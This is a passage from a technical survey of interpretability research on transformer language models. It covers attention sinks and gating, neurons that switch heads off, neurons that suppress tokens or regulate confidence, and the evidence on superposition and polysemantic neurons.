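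A third option is to gate the head's output. Qiu and colleagues use the current token's vector to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each head, then multiply the head's output by that number. A gate of 0.06 shrinks the output as much as a large shift of attention to BOS would. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that their gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94.

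When all heads shared one gate value, the massive activations also shrank, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. A shared gate can't turn one head off while leaving another on, so this result fits the idea that sinks control heads individually, as the neurons in GPT2-medium do.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested what a gate needs to depend on to remove attention sinks. Gates computed from the current token's representation removed them with little effect on prediction quality. Constant gates did not, and neither did gates that depended only on the token's identity or position. Some heads might attend to BOS simply because they are never useful, and a constant gate would be enough to replace the sink in those heads. Since constant gates weren't enough, sinks must be doing something that depends on context. A neuron that fires only on some tokens could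 also provide this context dependence.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a toy experiment that comes close to reproducing the circuit in GPT-2. A single head was trained to write something at some tokens and be suppressed at others, depending on one direction in the input. The head learned to amplify this direction in its queries and to attend to an empty token when its output should be suppressed. In GPT2-medium, a deactivation neuron writes a direction of this kind into the residual stream.

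The results with gates are strong evidence that sinks act as switches, but they don't show that switching is all sinks do, because a gate changes other things as well. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* notes that Qiu and colleagues attribute their models' better performance to added nonlinearity and sparsity, rather than specifically to the ability to output nothing.

Gates don't always remove the sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating reduced attention to the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly left the sink at the same token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that massive activations were smaller in gated models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, but followed the same pattern across layers. Some models instead have a learned sink score that belongs to no token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*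 (2026) reports that in one of these models, DeepSeek-V4, the first token still receives substantial attention, which suggests that several mechanisms can reduce the same head's output.

### Other purposes a sink could have

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* proposes that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each head averages information from several tokens, and if every layer did this at full strength, the vectors at different positions would become more and more alike. Súkeník and colleagues found that in most heads of the trained models they measured, more even attention does make tokens more similar. The over-mixing proposal is compatible with the on/off reading, since it would explain why it is useful for a head to be off, although researchers sometimes present the two as rivals.

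The paper also tested what happens when a trained model that had always seen the BOS token runs without it. The paper's measure of sink strength fell from about 91% on BOS to 0.05% without it. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%.

This shows that the model depends on BOS, but not why. Damage on this scale could come from losing useful information stored at BOS, or from heads that should be off writing unwanted information into the stream because they have lost their resting place. A second model, trained without BOS, formed a weaker sink at whatever token came first and had the same loss of 2.69, so the sink doesn't need a special token.

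Some attention sinks fit the on/off reading less well. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes sinks that turn a head off from broadcast sinks, which lead a head to write nearly the same output at many positions. Broadcast sinks have value vectors about as long as those of ordinary tokens, so vector length helps tell the two kinds apart. By this measure, BOS appears to turn off the median head in GPT2-medium, but heads with a much longer BOS output could be broadcasting.

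A broadcast from BOS in GPT-2 can't contain information about the text, since the BOS vector is always the same, but it could still be useful. Súkeník and colleagues cite a claim that sinks tag later tokens with a shared vector, and a separate finding that counting tokens sometimes requires a sink. For example, if a head attends equally to BOS and to every comma so far, BOS gets 1/2 of the attention after one comma, 1/4 after three and 1/10 after nine. The amount of the BOS vector in the output then indicates the number of commas. High attention to BOS in such a head would mean that there have been few commas, not that the head is off.

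In models that process images, attention sinks also form on image patches, which can come after other input and collect information from it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the model's output.

An inactive head can also attend to tokens other than BOS. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that inactive heads in Llama 2 7B and OLMo tend to have two sinks, the start token and the first delimiter, such as a full stop. If a neuron moved attention from one sink to the other, attention to BOS would change a lot while the head stayed off. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment on such models should therefore include measuring the norm of the head's output as well as its attention to BOS, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

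A head can also stop moving information between tokens by attending only to the current one, which makes it act like a small MLP layer. Súkeník and colleagues found that this pattern is common, but calculated that a sink usually requires smaller weights. *House of Cards* (2024) found no sinks in Google's Gemma 2 when averaging attention over heads, and attention went mainly to nearby tokens. Neurons that turn heads off through BOS would have little attention to BOS to adjust in such a model, unless individual heads differ from the average.

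### Head-controlling neurons in larger models

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) looked for such neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the same weight score but changed how it was scaled. Gurnee and colleagues had scaled only the neuron's output vector to length 1, so heads with large query and key weights could produce high scores more easily. Gerstner and Schütze scaled both vectors to length 1, which makes the score a cosine between −1 and 1 that can be compared across heads.

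They set the cutoff at about 0.71, an angle of at most 45 degrees between the neuron's output and the direction that raises the head's BOS score. This is very strict, since the cosine between random directions in OLMo's 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. Of the model's 352,256 neurons, 21 passed, and all 21 appeared to be deactivation neurons. A neuron well below the cutoff could still change a head's attention if it fired strongly, and Gurnee and colleagues published no count for GPT-2, so the low count doesn't show that such control is rarer in OLMo than in GPT-2.

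Seventeen of the 21 neurons also directly raise the scores of one large group of possible next tokens and lower those of another. For these 17, it is unclear whether the effect on a head is their function or a side effect. Gerstner and Schütze found no such second role for the other four.

It is also less certain that these neurons turn heads off rather than on. OLMo's neurons, like Llama's, can have strongly negative activations, so the same neuron could turn a head off in one context and on in another. Gerstner and Schütze guessed each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its two input vectors, a method they describe as not very trustworthy.

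Fourteen of the 21 neurons write roughly the opposite of a direction they detect, which may indicate when such neurons fire. A deactivation neuron like this would fire when the stream points away from BOS for its head, meaning that the head is about to attend to the text, and would then push the stream back towards BOS. This is an inference from the weights, not an observation of the neurons on real text. Gerstner and Schütze ran no ablations, so their count shows that OLMo has neurons with suitable weights but not that these neurons control any heads.

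*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) provides a broader way to search. It measures how well the output of every component aligns with the input of every later one in seven models, including GPT-2 medium. This produced 630 million candidate connections in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in the largest model, Pythia-6.9B. For a neuron and a head, however, the measure covers all the directions the head reads, not just the one that affects BOS. A high value could therefore belong to a neuron that turns the head off or to one that changes which word the head attends to. The map also shows only which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on real text.

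## Neurons that set confidence and neurons that promote or suppress words

A neuron in the last layer can change only the probabilities of the next token, because its output passes only through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix. It can't switch off an attention head, since no head comes after it. Gurnee and colleagues found that late neurons change these probabilities in two ways. A large family of them raises or lowers the probability of a particular group of tokens. A much smaller set makes the whole distribution flatter or sharper, with almost no effect on any particular token.

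### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

The product of the unembedding matrix and a neuron's output vector, W_U w_out, estimates the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues applied their automatic tests for universal neurons to these estimates instead of to the activations, and found three common patterns.

A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. One in GPT2-medium raises the logits of tokens for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. One suppresses tokens that contain an open parenthesis, and another suppresses the same year tokens. A partition neuron splits most of the vocabulary into two groups and raises the logits of one while lowering those of the other. In the paper's example, the neuron raises tokens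 that begin with a space and lowers all others. Since a leading space usually marks a new word in GPT-2's vocabulary, this makes the next token more likely to start a new word.

The three patterns produce distributions with different shapes, so a program can find them without knowing what any token means. The table gives figures for three invented neurons.

| Invented neuron | Effect per unit of activation | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
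|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +0.4 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.0016 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −0.4 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.0016 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +0.2 on half the tokens, −0.2 on the other half | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |

High kurtosis means a few tokens account for most of the variation, and the sign of the skew shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses them. A partition neuron has low kurtosis but much higher variance, because it affects almost every token. Real neurons also have small effects on all other tokens, so their statistics are less extreme.

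By these measures, almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT2-medium are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. This doesn't show that most universal neurons in the whole model have one of these three functions, because unigram neurons, the most common family, are mostly in the first two layers.

The classification comes from weights alone, so it doesn't show when a neuron fires. It also doesn't account for any change in the final LayerNorm, and it is more approximate for neurons further from the output.

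### Why the last layers suppress more than they promote

Gurnee and colleagues calculated the skew and kurtosis for every neuron in all five GPT2-medium models. From about the middle of the network, prediction neurons become more common with each layer. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly become much more numerous. The pattern is almost the same in all five models.

This result could have been a side effect of GPT-2's design, which uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same thing. Geva and colleagues had earlier proposed that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues amend this to say that late MLP layers both promote and suppress them.

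Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations of suppression neurons on ordinary text. The neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year, even though this lowers the probability of the right answer. The researchers suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and a year often follows in such places.

The text "The treaty was signed in" could continue with a year, a month or a city. Suppose the earlier layers give a year a probability of 90%, but in texts like this a year follows only 70% of the time. The log-odds of a year are then 2.20 when they should be 0.85. Three suppression neurons that each subtract 0.45 from the year logits would correct the overestimate. They would make the prediction slightly worse whenever a year did follow, but better on average.

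GPT2-medium has many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons for the same class of tokens. Based on this and the firing pattern, Gurnee and colleagues hypothesize that the neurons form an ensemble that estimates whether a year comes next more reliably than any one of them could. They offer a similar explanation for near-duplicate neurons. Researchers have since also found small groups of neurons that together suppress a single word.

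The ensemble hypothesis has less support than the three patterns. The researchers didn't measure whether the neurons' errors are independent, and they didn't remove the suppression neurons to see whether the model then predicts years too often. The same firing pattern would appear if a neuron detected how strongly the stream already favoured a year and suppressed years in proportion. That neuron's errors would depend on those of the earlier neurons.

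This suppression could also contribute to self-repair, in which later components partly compensate when an experimenter deletes an earlier one. If the deleted component promoted years, the suppression neurons would have less to respond to and would subtract less. Gurnee and colleagues mention this connection but do not test it.

### A neuron with large weights and almost no direct effect

Because of weight decay, Gurnee and colleagues expected the neurons with the largest weights to be important. Most were uninteresting and responded to the BOS token. But the neuron that ranked 15th in GPT2-medium had the lowest variance in its effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. This was neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer when counting from zero.

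Variance is the right measure because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a neuron with almost no variance in W_U w_out has almost no direct effect on the probabilities. No later layer can use its output either, so training had apparently kept a neuron with large weights that did nothing.

The explanation lies in the final LayerNorm:

logits = W_U × (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

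Suppose the residual stream x is the sum of two parts, one that affects the logits through the unembedding matrix and one that the matrix maps to zero. Lengthening the second part doesn't change any logit directly, but it raises the standard deviation of x. LayerNorm divides x by its standard deviation, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

With a vocabulary of three tokens, let the logits be 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Entropy measures how spread out they are:

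entropy = −Σ p × ln p

The entropy is 0 if one token is certain, and 1.10 nats if all three are equally likely. In this example it is 0.44. If a neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy rises to 0.83. The order of the tokens doesn't change. Setting the sampling temperature to 2 has the same effect.

This also explains the large weights. Adding a perpendicular vector doubles the stream's length only if the vector is 1.73 times as long as the stream, because 1² + 1.73² ≈ 2². A vector a tenth as long as the stream would shrink the logits by only 0.5%. Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of neuron an entropy neuron.

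To test the idea, they ran the model with the activation of neuron 945 fixed at increasingly large values. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with very large weights or very low logit variance. As the activation of neuron 945 rose, the LayerNorm divisor and the entropy increased sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. The model's loss rose or fell depending on whether the model was initially underconfident or overconfident.

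Neuron 2882 in layer 22 has the opposite effect. Raising its activation lowered the divisor and the entropy, which makes it an anti-entropy neuron. It also has large weights, and its output vector points in nearly the opposite direction to that of neuron 945 (cosine −0.886). GPT2-small has an even more pronounced pair.

An anti-entropy neuron can shorten the stream only by cancelling part of what the stream already contains. Suppose the stream has length 10 in all other directions and 6 in the entropy neuron's direction, so its total length is 11.7. If the entropy neuron adds 4, the total becomes 14.1 and the logits shrink by 18%. If the anti-entropy neuron subtracts 4, the total becomes 10.2 and the logits grow by 14%.

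Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that setting a neuron to a fixed value shows what the neuron can do, but the model may not use it that way on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated. One possible reason is that raising the activation can make the stream shorter. For example, if the stream's component in the neuron's direction is −6, adding 4 brings it to −2.

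### How entropy neurons work on ordinary text

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, examined what these neurons do at their natural activations. Katz and Belinkov had noticed the same type of neuron in 2023 and speculated that it adds a constant bias to the stream. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last layer, where a neuron has no other route to the output. In GPT-2 small they plotted the size of each neuron's output vector against this measure:

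LogitVar = variance over all tokens t of the cosine between w_out and the unembedding vector of t

They selected six neurons with large output vectors and low LogitVar. They then set each neuron's activation to its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the loss changed at each token, up or down. This is the neuron's total effect. To get the direct effect, they repeated the ablation but kept the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. The share that passes through LayerNorm is then

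LayerNorm share = 1 − direct effect / total effect

If removing a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but only by 0.002 with the divisor held fixed, then 80% of the effect comes through the divisor. The total effect and the direct effect (with the divisor fixed) did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the difference was large for the entropy neurons. For some of them, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. This is much better evidence than the results from fixing activations, because ablation removes variation that occurs naturally.

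All six entropy neurons have long output vectors that barely affect the logits directly, because they write almost exclusively into a near-null space of the unembedding matrix, a part of the stream that the matrix maps almost to zero. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 50,257, so it could in principle give every direction in the stream some effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues split the matrix by singular value decomposition, which finds 768 perpendicular directions in the stream and a number for each that measures how strongly the matrix stretches it. These numbers fall sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction, and the last dozen directions form the near-null space.

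The fraction of a neuron's output that lies in this space is

ρ = length of the part of w_out in the near-null space / length of w_out

If w_out has length 5 and the part in the near-null space has length 4.8, ρ is 0.96. A random direction in GPT-2 small would have a ρ of about 0.125, the square root of 12/768. The neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest LayerNorm shares, so a measurement of the weights predicts the result of an intervention.

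The same relationship held in six other models: GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, Microsoft's Phi-2, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA2 7B. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma. In those models, most of the effect goes through the logits, so the description of a neuron that changes only confidence fits less well.

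Dropout on the residual stream may explain part of the difference, because the redundancy it encourages could leave some directions unused. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. The comparison covered only one pair of models, and it examined the near-null space rather than the neurons that write into it.

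The researchers tested one of the six neurons, number 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, by capping its activation at its average value, so that it could fall below the average but not rise above it. With the cap, the model did slightly better on tokens it had predicted correctly and much worse on some that it had confidently got wrong. In one text, the model strongly but wrongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity made the error less severe.

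The logits in the earlier example show why this trade can be worthwhile. Halving them raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the top-ranked token is correct, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third-ranked token is correct. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same trade-off.

### Neurons that shift predictions towards or away from common words

A model with no information about the context does best by predicting each token in proportion to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues found that the more uncertain Pythia-410M is, as measured by the entropy of its output, the closer its output is to the token frequencies in the Pile, its training text. They therefore looked for neurons that move the output toward or away from these frequencies.

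They represented the axis by a vector v_freq with one entry per token:

v_freq(t) = ln(frequency of t) − average of ln(frequency) over all tokens

Adding 0.1 × v_freq to the logits doubles the odds of a token relative to one a thousand times rarer, since 0.1 × ln 1000 is 0.69, or about ln 2. As with the entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues measured each neuron's total effect on the loss and then its direct effect with the logits' component along v_freq held constant. Some neurons in the last layer, which they call token frequency neurons, lost much of their effect when that component could not change. The evidence for these neurons comes from interventions on ordinary text.

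Token frequency neurons also appear in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B, where around 60% of the effect of the clearest ones went through the frequency axis. In GPT-2 small, though, the entropy neurons changed the distance between the model's output and the token frequencies much more than the token frequency neurons did. A few neurons in both models had negative shares, meaning that blocking the frequency axis made their effect larger. Their influence along that axis must therefore normally offset part of their other effects.

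When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M fires, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which surprisingly moves the output closer to the token frequencies. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a single direction in the residual stream that governs how much a model relies on token frequencies. It argues that a token frequency neuron works exactly to the extent that it writes along this direction, which is spread over many coordinates of the final residual stream. An attention head or a vector added by an experimenter can have the same effect. On this account, the neurons adjust the model's reliance on token frequencies but do not store the frequencies.

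A token frequency neuron may have one clear function, but it shares that function with any other component that writes in the same direction. A researcher who explained only the neurons would therefore miss part of how the model controls its reliance on common words.

### Confidence in repeated text

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* examines repeated passages in its most detailed case study. Induction heads help models continue such passages, and models become very confident in them, sometimes too confident. The researchers repeated 100-token stretches of web text and recorded the activations of the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. During the repetition, loss and entropy fell, and the average activation of four of the six neurons changed substantially.

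They then stopped these changes by clipping each neuron's activation to its average from the first 100 tokens. Clipping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. Clipping neurons 584 and 2123 slightly raised the entropy, so not every entropy neuron raises it. In 1,000 passages of natural text that repeated a sequence of six tokens, clipping neuron 2378 had a smaller effect, lowering the entropy by at most 20%.

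Neuron 2870 fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when caution is sensible because the repetition may not continue. For example, if "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier in a text, a second "Mr." may well introduce somebody else.

The signal that activates these neurons starts in the induction heads. When the researchers turned off an induction head through BOS, neuron 2378's average activation during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over the repeated half of the text, the activation was still about 8. That average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is being repeated.

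Most of this signal travels indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and one attention head in the last layer contribute most to the change in activation. Supplying the average output during the first half of the text, where nothing had yet repeated, barely activated the neurons, so some other condition must also hold. The researchers leave the rest of the circuit to future work.

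Token frequency neurons also respond to repetition, and the same neuron can raise or lower a model's confidence depending on the text. Neuron 417 in Pythia-410M made the model less confident in the earlier experiment. In repeated text it made the model more confident, since clipping it raised the entropy. Its output vector is the same in both cases, but promoting rare tokens at the expense of common ones can flatten one distribution and sharpen another, depending on which tokens the model already favours.

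### Later tests of entropy neurons

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced division by the standard deviation with division by a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so it could adapt. For GPT-2 medium, the loss on a filtered version of the Pile rose only from 2.54 to 2.64.

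OpenAI's original GPT-2 medium has different weights from the replications that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Its three strongest entropy neurons also stood out in the version without LayerNorm. Setting any of them to its average activation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

This result is clear, but it follows almost directly from the arithmetic. With a constant divisor, a last-layer neuron can affect the output only through its direct effect on the logits. The experiment confirms that this direct effect is negligible for these neurons, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model needs them. A control model given the same amount of extra training but with LayerNorm kept also depended on them less than the original did, so the training alone weakened them somewhat.

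The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first gap as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) One would expect these changes if the model had lost a mechanism that limits its confidence. Baroni and colleagues think overconfidence increased too much for the loss of the entropy neurons to be the only cause, since removing LayerNorm also changes the input to every other component.

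They also measured the error from treating the LayerNorm divisor as fixed. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, estimates made this way differed from the true direct effect on the correct token's logit by an average of 49% of that effect's size. This figure is for heads, but the classification of prediction and suppression neurons ignores the divisor in the same way.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect a model's answers as well as its confidence. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from its training, or produce something else. They identified entropy neurons by low LogitVar and high ρ, which selected at most about 0.2% of the last layer's neurons in each model. They then set these neurons to their average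 activations and compared the results with those from doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

Ablating the entropy neurons changed the type of answer on only 0.1 to 1.0% of prompts. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, this was still a larger share than for about 98 or 99 of the 100 random sets of neurons. In Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, it was larger than for 91 to 93 of them. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. The table shows how often each type of answer changed to a copied one, with the average for random sets in brackets.

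| Model | From some other answer to a copied one | From the trained answer to a copied one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

The paper's evidence that entropy neurons favour trained knowledge over the context is weak. In three of the five models, removing these neurons turned answers from training into copied ones less often than removing random neurons did. Only Mistral-7B shows a clear effect in the predicted direction. Removing the entropy neurons did make four of the models copy from the context more often in cases where they had previously given neither expected answer.

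Small effects are expected, because the models always answered with their most probable token, and an entropy neuron by definition doesn't change how tokens are ranked, so it can't change which one comes first. The effect also depended heavily on the replacement value. Setting the neurons in Llama-3-8B to an unusually high activation changed the type of answer on 99.5% of prompts, while setting them to the median changed it on 0.1%. The smaller figures are a better guide to what the neurons ordinarily do, because an extreme value pushes the model far from its normal state.

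The study also found that, contrary to the original description, the neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons. A neuron with small output weights could still increase the norm of the residual stream if it is strongly active. A search that requires large weights, like those in the first two studies, would miss these neurons.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to make it overconfident, and entropy neurons were a plausible cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the entropy neurons of models before and after post-training, including versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It found that the two sets largely overlapped and concluded that entropy neurons do not account for the difference in confidence. The overlap makes it unlikely that post-training creates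 new entropy neurons or removes old ones. It is weaker evidence that their influence stays the same, because a neuron with unchanged output weights can still fire more or less strongly when earlier layers change.

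## The case that clear single-purpose neurons are the exception

In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues cited the small share of universal neurons as evidence against using the neuron as the unit of explanation. If separately trained models learn the same features, and each feature has its own neuron, then most neurons should have a counterpart in the other models. Very few do, so at least one of the two assumptions must be wrong. Researchers who think single-purpose neurons are exceptions reject the second, arguing that a network spreads most features over several neurons and that most neurons help to represent several features.

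Gurnee and colleagues had hoped that universality would give a rough count of the independently meaningful neurons. But clear neurons can fail the universality test even if neither model spreads a feature over several neurons. Suppose one model has a neuron for all computer code, which makes up 5% of tokens, and another has five neurons for five programming languages, each 1% of tokens. Even if each of the six fires on all of its own code and nothing else, the code neuron's correlation with each language neuron is only about 0.44, so none of the six would count as universal. The case that clear neurons are the exception therefore also needs a reason to expect networks to share neurons between features, and direct evidence that they do.

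### Why a network would share its neurons

The reason comes from the superposition hypothesis. Consider a layer with two neurons that has to represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature gets a direction at 120° to the other two, written here as the activations of the two neurons:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

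| Active features | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, the readings are correct, because the cut at zero removes the unwanted −0.5s. If two are active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

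Whether sharing neurons is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p. Exactly two features are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a total squared error of 0.5, and all three are active with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving A and B a neuron each and ignoring C would produce an average error of p. If p is 1%, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015 and dedicated neurons give 0.01, which is about 66 times as much. Dedicated neurons are better only if p is above about 46%.

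*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states that superposition improves performance only if features are active rarely enough. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, add that features that can never occur together are ideal for superposition. A token can't be the end of both "social security" and "prime factors", so features for these two phrases never interfere in the way A and B do above. There are also many such features. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and the researchers think it has probably learned about more people than that.

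The argument allows for some single-purpose neurons, since the most important features in very small networks tended to get their own neurons. Someone who thinks clear neurons are exceptions can therefore accept every example of a universal neuron with a clear meaning, and say that these neurons represent the few features important enough to get their own.

The example with three features shows only how a network can store features that it has already computed. An MLP layer also has to compute features, and its neurons' activation functions create additional interference that researchers understand less well. GPT-2's neurons can't produce the example's activation of −0.87, since the GELU never goes below about −0.17. So the argument is a good reason to expect shared neurons, but we can't use it to work out what fraction of neurons in a trained model are shared.

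*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to expect polysemantic neurons even without superposition. In its example, a model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. The text contains four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the model predicts correctly in that case and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

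Bricken and colleagues hoped to build models with clean neurons by forcing activations to be sparse. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were not clean. This strengthens the case considerably, because it no longer depends on superposition being the right account of trained models.

### Shared and dedicated neurons in Pythia

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to look for both kinds of neuron in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the single neuron that best detects the property. They probed for more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text.

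Their best evidence for sharing comes from 21 compound words such as "social security". For each one, they looked for neurons that fire on the full phrase but not when either word is paired with a different one. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a much wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron near the start of the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

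That neuron also shows how easily a polysemantic neuron can look like it has a single purpose. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". A researcher who inspected only those examples would probably have called it a neuron for one piece of German vocabulary.

The model can still detect a phrase reliably by combining several of these neurons. Suppose three neurons each reach 3 on "social security" and up to 5 on other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. No single neuron can identify "social security", because some other phrase activates each one more strongly. But their sum is 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for anything else. The researchers found three real neurons in one layer of Pythia-1B whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other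 combination of tokens they observed.

Individual neurons also predicted the compound words better than random mixtures of neurons, and usually one to five neurons stood out for each phrase. So even in these layers, the model doesn't spread a feature evenly over thousands of neurons.

The researchers also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In an idealised model of phrase detection, shared neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases so that weak interference doesn't activate them. In the Pythia models, this combination was far more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This suggests superposition there, but universal neurons also tend to have large weights and strongly negative biases compared with other neurons in their layer. A neuron that detects one rare thing must also stay inactive when its inputs are weak, so we can't distinguish the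 two kinds by their weights alone.

A probe that needs several neurons to detect a feature does not prove superposition either. A model might recognise athletes with one single-purpose neuron for each sport, or living female footballers by combining single-purpose neurons for "living", "female" and "football". Probes with one neuron would do badly in both cases, even though every neuron has a single meaning. The compound-word result avoids this problem because the researchers looked at what else the neurons responded to.

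For features of a whole passage, by contrast, the researchers found neurons that seemed to be active only on one kind of text, such as French, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. Most were in the middle layers. The Go neuron in Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that also use it. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, and hardly affected other text.

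These neurons are good candidates for being dedicated to a single feature. Whether a text is French matters for predicting every token in it. A French passage can also be about law or contain a quotation, so the French feature occurs alongside many others, and sharing a neuron with them would cause more interference.

The researchers did not claim to have proved that these neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many code neurons do not fire on code comments. It is also very hard to rule out a second, rare meaning. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full data. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the comparison text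 to affect the score.

The study thus suggests that early neurons jointly represent many phrases, while some middle-layer neurons have one clear role. It doesn't measure how common either kind is, because the researchers chose the features first and then looked for the best neuron for each, rather than sampling neurons at random.

### Rating neurons against learned features

Bricken and colleagues did sample neurons, and compared them with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. They trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens, then trained an SAE on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The SAE approximates each vector as

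activations ≈ constant + Σ (strength of feature i × direction of feature i)

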